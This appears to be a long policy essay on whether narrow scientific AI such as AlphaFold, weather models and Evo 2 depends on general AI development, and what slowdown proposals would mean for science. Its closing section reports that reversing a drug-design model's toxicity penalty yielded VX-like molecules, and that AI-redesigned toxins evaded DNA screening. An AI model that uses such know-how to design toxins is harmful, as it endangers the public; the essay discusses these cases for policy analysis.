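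The advantages also reinforce one another. Chips attract researchers, well-known researchers attract more researchers, and a famous result makes managers more willing to pay for more chips. Giving 40% of the credit to talent and 30% to compute would have no clear meaning if a laboratory would not have had either one without the other.

FourCastNet comes closest to separating these factors, because nearly half its authors came from outside NVIDIA. But the paper credits the team as a whole, and nobody repeated the project without NVIDIA for comparison.

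## Whether narrow science can advance without general AI developers

If governments agreed to slow down general AI, protein research and weather forecasting might slow down too, because narrow models depend on network designs, chips, software and trained people that the general AI industry pays for. How much they would slow depends on what the agreement restricted and how much of their progress comes from new general AI research rather than existing work.

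### How quickly science borrows from general AI

Scientists adopted many of the methods behind the best-known narrow models within three years of their publication. Companies had developed most of those methods for other purposes.

| Method | Original purpose and developer | Published | Scientific model that used it | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | Image recognition, Microsoft | 2015 | Xu's protein contact predictor, 2017 | 2 |
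| BERT's fill-in-the-gap training | Language, Google | 2018 | AlphaFold 2, 2020 | 2 |
| Vision transformer | Image recognition, Google | 2020 | FourCastNet, 2022 | 2 |
| Modern diffusion model | Image generation, UC Berkeley | 2020 | GenCast, 2023 | 3 |
| Swin transformer | Image recognition, Microsoft | 2021 | Pangu-Weather, 2022 | 1 |
| Graph network on a mesh | Physical simulation, DeepMind | 2021 | Keisler's weather model, 2022 | 1 |

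If general AI research had stopped at the end of 2016, nobody would have had the transformer, the attention-based design that Google researchers published in 2017. DeepMind could still have built AlphaFold 1, which used older image-recognition methods, but probably not AlphaFold 2 in the form it took. A halt today would presumably also prevent some scientific models from being built, though nobody can say which ones.

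DeepMind's confidence also came from general research. In a 2026 interview on Huge Conversations, Hassabis said he took AlphaGo, the company's Go-playing program, as the signal to turn to scientific problems. DeepMind had used Go to test general learning methods, and AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, around the time the company began working on protein structure.

Chips and software also connect narrow science to general AI developers. AI companies' purchases help pay for each new generation of accelerators, and Keisler credited one such generation with making his model possible. He and ECMWF both used free software from Google or Meta. If those companies stopped maintaining it, scientists would have to find someone else to do it.

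### What would survive a slowdown

Researchers would still know how to use methods such as attention if a government stopped a training run. Universities rebuilt AlphaFold, and ECMWF built AIFS, largely from published methods. The final training runs were much smaller than those of general AI, so a limit aimed at the largest language models wouldn't apply to them.

Inventing the methods didn't require the largest computers either. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the transformer's inventors used about as much data and compute as researchers already had. A rule limiting only the largest training runs would therefore have allowed every method in the table, while a ban on all general AI research would have blocked most of them. People who disagree about whether narrow science can be separated from general AI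 often have different restrictions in mind.

Companies paid for small experiments partly because they hoped to use the results on a large scale. If governments ruled out large-scale use, some of that funding would disappear. The diffusion work at Berkeley suggests that universities would continue part of the research, but probably more slowly.

A slowdown might also help scientific institutes. If AI companies bought fewer chips and hired fewer people, chips and staff would cost everyone else less. Nobody has tried this, so it is hard to say whether the savings would make up for the lost research.

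### Three kinds of dependence

Narrow science can depend on existing general AI research, on future general AI research, or on the companies that house scientific projects. Governments have different options in each case.

Narrow science's dependence on past research puts almost no limit on policy towards general AI. GraphCast needed graph networks, but DeepMind had already published them. If narrow science depended on general AI developers only for past research, governments could stop general AI development and narrow models would keep improving, because scientists could still collect better data and adapt old designs. ECMWF is doing this by adding ocean waves and snow to AIFS. Governments would only need to keep the methods, software and older chips available.

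A complete halt to AI research would deprive scientists of future model designs, better chips and more capable coding assistants. Governments could still limit the largest training runs while paying universities to study methods on a smaller scale. They could also accept some delay in science in exchange for greater safety. The delay might be slight for weather models, which already work well, and longer for problems such as how proteins change shape, where existing model designs keep failing.

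Dependence on companies as hosts is the easiest to remove, at least in theory. A scientific team inside Google relies on the company for computers, salaries and a willingness to wait for results. Fortune reports that Hassabis considers commercial success vital to keeping AlphaFold free. If he is right, a policy that cut the company's income from general AI could also cut its scientific work. A government would then have to exempt such projects or find them another host. But leaving the companies alone doesn't protect the projects, since Google broke up the AlphaFold team while spending heavily on general AI.

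Hassabis told Huge Conversations that a small team at the European Bioinformatics Institute already updates AlphaFold's database of predicted structures every year. He had decided to predict structures for all 200 million known proteins after estimating that it would take about a year. At ten seconds per protein, finishing in a year would take 63 machines. The AlphaFold 2 paper gives closer to a minute for a medium-sized protein, which raises the number to about 380 GPUs. A public supercomputing centre could have managed that, though the searches for related sequences would have added to the work.

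A drug discovery company can also host narrow scientific work. Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs raised $2.1 billion in a round led by the investment firm Thrive Capital. Hassabis told Fortune that Isomorphic wanted more compute, but "not the same amount of compute an AGI lab needs". Investors will evidently pay for specialised work when they expect it to produce drugs, but they have less reason to pay for a free database.

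### Tool AI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wants governments to deliberately separate narrow scientific progress from general AI development. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay he revised in 2025, Aguirre (2023) argues for preventing developers from building AI that combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy. They could still build systems that lack at least one of these, which he calls tools. The essay's chapter *Engineering the future* describes what people could build with them.

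Aguirre's main proposal is to cap computing at 10²⁷ FLOP for any training run and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for any running system. The training cap is about 27,000 times what Pangu-Weather used, and no other scientific system with known compute used more than Pangu-Weather. Aguirre would also add stricter legal liability and safety rules for systems that combine more of the three properties. AlphaFold is extremely capable, but it does only one job and never acts by itself, so it would face much lighter rules than an autonomous general system.

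Aguirre also responds to the worry about chips in Keep The Future Human. He expects the limits to leave room for an "enormous AI and AI hardware industry", which would keep improving accelerators. This is plausible as long as customers want AI tools nearly as much as AI that can replace workers. Much of the present investment may depend on the hope of replacing workers, in which case the industry would shrink more than he expects.

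Not all other advocates of tool AI want it to be narrow. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, popularised the distinction between tools and agents in 2012. A tool in his sense gives users information and leaves them to act, but it could cover every subject. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed a similar "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict without goals of its own. Building it would require continued research on general AI, whereas building a better AlphaFold might not.

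The best-known objection came from the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued in 2016 that tools tend to turn into agents because a system that can act is more useful than one that waits for a person. His argument applies more to research assistants than to structure predictors. A biologist benefits from an assistant that can plan and run an analysis alone, but doesn't need AlphaFold to plan anything.

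### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related programme called d/acc in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The d stands for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. This resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin is more worried about giving governments or companies the power to choose which technologies to speed up.

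A small weather model that any country can run fits his programme well, because it is about as decentralised as AI can be and helps people prepare for storms. Protein models fit less well because they could also help attackers.

In January 2025, Buterin added a proposal for emergencies. Large AI chips would need fresh authorisation every week from several international bodies, and withholding it could cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two. He designed the authorisation to cover all the chips or none, which would stop anyone from keeping favoured machines running but would also rule out an exemption for science. Weather centres and protein laboratories would have to share whatever compute remained, or use chips too small for the rule to cover. Since a model like AIFS needs little compute to make a forecast, daily forecasts would probably continue while larger training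 runs waited.

### Hassabis's preferred history

Hassabis, who heads the laboratory behind AlphaFold, has said he wanted something close to a separation of narrow science from general AI development. He told The Guardian in August 2025 that he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". Crouse (2025) reported on the interview in *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’*, and an interviewer on Huge Conversations later read the passage back to Hassabis.

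Hassabis stood by the remark. Ideally, he said, the best scientists would have built artificial general intelligence together, in an effort like CERN, the international physics laboratory. They would have made sure they understood each step before taking the next, even if that took ten or twenty years longer. Meanwhile, they would have made "many types of AlphaFolds", giving people new medicines and materials without waiting for general AI. He had said much the same in Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024), shortly after winning the Nobel Prize.

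The narrow science Hassabis described would still have relied on general AI developers. The scientists building his specialised systems would have used general algorithms that they were developing on the way to general AI. He wanted to avoid the commercial race, and he thought slower general research would have been enough to support the science.

He gave two reasons why history went differently. Language was easier for AI than he and his colleagues had expected, and OpenAI released ChatGPT, whose popularity surprised even its makers. He also saw advantages in the race, since the public can use systems only three to six months behind those in the laboratories, and millions of users find faults that internal tests miss.

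He gave this account long after the events, and he helped run the race he regrets. He also doesn't say who would have funded twenty years of patient work. Governments fund CERN, but DeepMind's money came from Google. Still, part of the alternative he describes did happen, since DeepMind built AlphaFold 2 and the first GraphCast before the race reached full speed.

### Whether the 2026 calls to slow down exempt science

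In 2026, researchers, companies and politicians began asking for ways to slow or "pace" the most advanced AI. Their requests mostly don't cover narrow scientific models, because of how they described the AI they were targeting rather than because they wrote in an exemption.

The narrowest request came in July, when 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reprints it in full. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI that does AI research. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter doesn't mention narrow systems or science, but the request wouldn't cover a weather model, because a weather model doesn't automate AI research.

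Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His three steps, as described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, concern companies at the frontier, although "AI models" read literally includes AlphaFold. The steps would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, coordinate limits within democratic countries, and then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* quotes him as saying that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and also quotes Hassabis, who wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward".

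Legislators behind three state AI safety laws had made a similar appeal earlier that month, in a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026). They want the companies to agree on a pace until safety research has overtaken the race to build "highly capable AI systems". The legislators were plainly thinking of general systems, though the phrase might also cover a very good forecasting model.

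Two earlier appeals had clearer boundaries. The open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and none of the six scientific systems came near that threshold. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The statement had over 50,000 signatures when AI Safety Newsletter covered it, and its introduction praised the potential of AI tools to improve health and prosperity.

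The details of an agreement could still matter for scientific teams inside the large companies. If it limited the size of individual training runs, DeepMind could train weather models freely. If it limited each company's total compute, the company would have to divide a fixed allowance between those models and Gemini, which earns more money. An exemption for science would solve this, but companies might then relabel general models as scientific ones. Regulators could reduce that risk by exempting only models that can do a single task.

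Past restrictions on general models did not stop narrow ones. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Microsoft released Aurora 1.5 the same summer. But these restrictions only briefly limited access to finished models, so they can't show what a long limit on training would do.

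Amodei also wants to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, a less targeted measure because the same chips work equally well for protein models and chatbots. The United States has limited such sales since October 2022, yet a Beijing partnership still leads the materials leaderboard. This is only one field, and its computing needs are modest, but the restrictions would have to leave fields like it unharmed for narrow science to keep advancing.

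### Other homes for scientific AI

Governments and donors have started to build alternatives to the companies. These alternatives differ mainly in whether they supply computers, money or a new kind of team.

| Programme | Budget | What it offers | Company involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused research organisations | $50 million from two donors in 2023, for two organisations | A team with one goal for about five years | Varies |
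| Isambard-AI, Bristol | £225 million | 5,448 GPUs for British researchers | HPE built it with NVIDIA chips |
| NAIRR, United States | $2.6 billion over six years proposed in 2023; running as a smaller pilot since 2024 | Compute, data and models for academics | NVIDIA pledged $30 million in services and Microsoft $20 million |
| Genesis Mission, United States | Over $320 million announced in December 2025 | A shared AI platform for 17 national laboratories | Agreements with 24 organisations, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic |
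| Arc Institute, California | $650 million at its founding in 2021 | Long-term funding for biologists, and its own models | NVIDIA helped build its largest model |

Focused research organisations are an attempt to copy the way companies organise work. In *Nature* in 2022, Adam Marblestone and colleagues argued that some projects are too large for one university laboratory and too unprofitable for a start-up. They proposed non-profit teams with full-time engineers, a fixed goal and an end date. This model is close to AlQuraishi's "fast and focused" research.

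Marblestone's own non-profit, Convergent Research, has since launched several such organisations. E11 Bio develops methods for mapping the connections in brains, and EvE Bio measures how existing drugs act on many human proteins and publishes the results. The Lean FRO maintains Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. DeepMind used Lean to train AlphaProof, its system for proving theorems, so companies can depend on these organisations too. But most of the early teams make instruments, software or data. They haven't yet shown that a focused non-profit can beat a company at building a model like AlphaFold, though the Protein Data Bank and ERA5 suggest that such models start with good data.

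Sam Rodriques, who co-wrote the article, went on to found FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI assistants for biologists and chemists. This new kind of organisation is funded by donors rather than customers and doesn't need a company to host its work. But its assistants run largely on language models from AI companies, so it still depends on continuing general research.

Public computers solve a different problem. At the utilisation assumed for the earlier estimates, 1% of Isambard-AI could repeat Aurora's initial training in about three days. By the same arithmetic, the whole machine could reach GPT-4's training compute in roughly five months:

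5,448 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 × (1.24 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A public computer therefore gives narrow science an advantage only if its managers choose to prioritise such projects. Sastry and colleagues include this kind of allocation among the possible uses of compute policy, since governments could give more computing power to beneficial projects as well as deny it to dangerous ones.

NAIRR, the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, relies more on donated services. Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that papers acknowledging hardware or supercomputer time were more likely to adapt a model and to use open models. Cloud credits, which they had linked to closed models, were not associated with greater use of AI overall. This is a reason to prefer shared machines to cloud credits, though not proof that they work better. They also note that NAIRR still lacks permanent authorisation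 in law, while federal science funding is shrinking. This makes it hard to plan a five-year scientific project.

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy is to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and data in one platform, with both scientific models and AI agents that can plan and run experiments. The laboratories have decades of data and some of the world's fastest computers, which makes the mission the best-equipped public alternative to general AI developers. It is also the alternative least separate from general AI. DeepMind offered all 17 of the department's laboratories its Gemini-based co-scientist. The programme could speed up a great deal of science, but it would also give general AI developers data, expert feedback and a large customer.

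Philanthropic institutes have gone furthest in building models of their own. In February 2025, the Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life. It has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each letter, which gives

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

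Evo 2's training compute was about 60 times Pangu-Weather's and a tenth of GPT-4's. Arc needed more than 2,000 NVIDIA H100s and help from NVIDIA's engineers. Evo 2 is good evidence that a non-profit can lead a large scientific project, but it weakens the claim that narrow models always need little compute to train. If biology models keep using more compute, a limit set well below Aguirre's could start to affect them.

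### If general models overtake specialised ones

Separating narrow science from general AI would be worth less if general models became better at the same tasks. This has already happened in competition mathematics. In July 2024, DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached the silver-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, a version of the general model Gemini reached the gold-medal standard, working in ordinary English within the contest's time limit.

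Mathematics suits language models unusually well because people write it in words and symbols. Weather is harder to fit into that form, since one GraphCast state contains about 236 million numbers. A chatbot is more likely to write the program that trains a better GraphCast than to write out tomorrow's atmosphere number by number. Forecasters would then still use a specialised model, but its builders would depend on a general one.

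This would strengthen the dependence on continuing research. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his hopes seem to rest on general AI of this kind. If he is right, even the extra year or two he wants for safety work would delay some cures, and many specialised models like AlphaFold would be a poor replacement for general AI. If Hassabis's preferred history was realistic, specialised models could have delivered a good part of the benefit first. The evidence doesn't settle which view is right, because the counts of what scientists use end before the most capable assistants appeared.

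A narrow model can still be worth having after a general one outperforms it. Governments subsidised solar power while coal was cheaper because they wanted electricity without the pollution. They might likewise accept a somewhat less capable scientific model that can't write malware or act by itself. How much capability they would give up depends on the field, and the loss would be easier to accept in forecasting rainfall than in treating cancer.

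### Dangerous narrow models

Some narrow models are dangerous because of the specialised knowledge built into them. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, described an experiment with their drug-design software, which normally penalised toxic molecules. When they changed it to reward toxicity, it proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted to be more toxic. The researchers did not synthesise any of the molecules, which a real attacker would still have had to do. But the experiment needed neither a general AI system nor a large computer.

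Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this gap in compute-based policy. They recommend exempting small-scale computing, partly to protect privacy. That exemption would cover someone designing poisons as well as a university's weather model. They list "low-compute narrow models with dangerous capabilities" among the problems that such a policy can't handle.

President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but set the threshold at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before Arc released Evo 2, whose training used about 22 times the lower threshold. As a precaution, Arc trained the model without data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Evo 2 therefore performs poorly on those viruses, although someone with the right data could try to train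 it further.

Such a threshold covers large models whether or not they are dangerous, and misses small ones like the drug-design software. For biological threats, governments can also act when a design is made into a physical object. Companies that make DNA to order can check each request against known toxins and pathogens. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI-redesigned toxins could pass these checks, and worked with the screening companies on an update that caught nearly all of the designs most likely to work. The checks don't require slowing protein research, but they don't address poisons such as VX, which chemists make without DNA.
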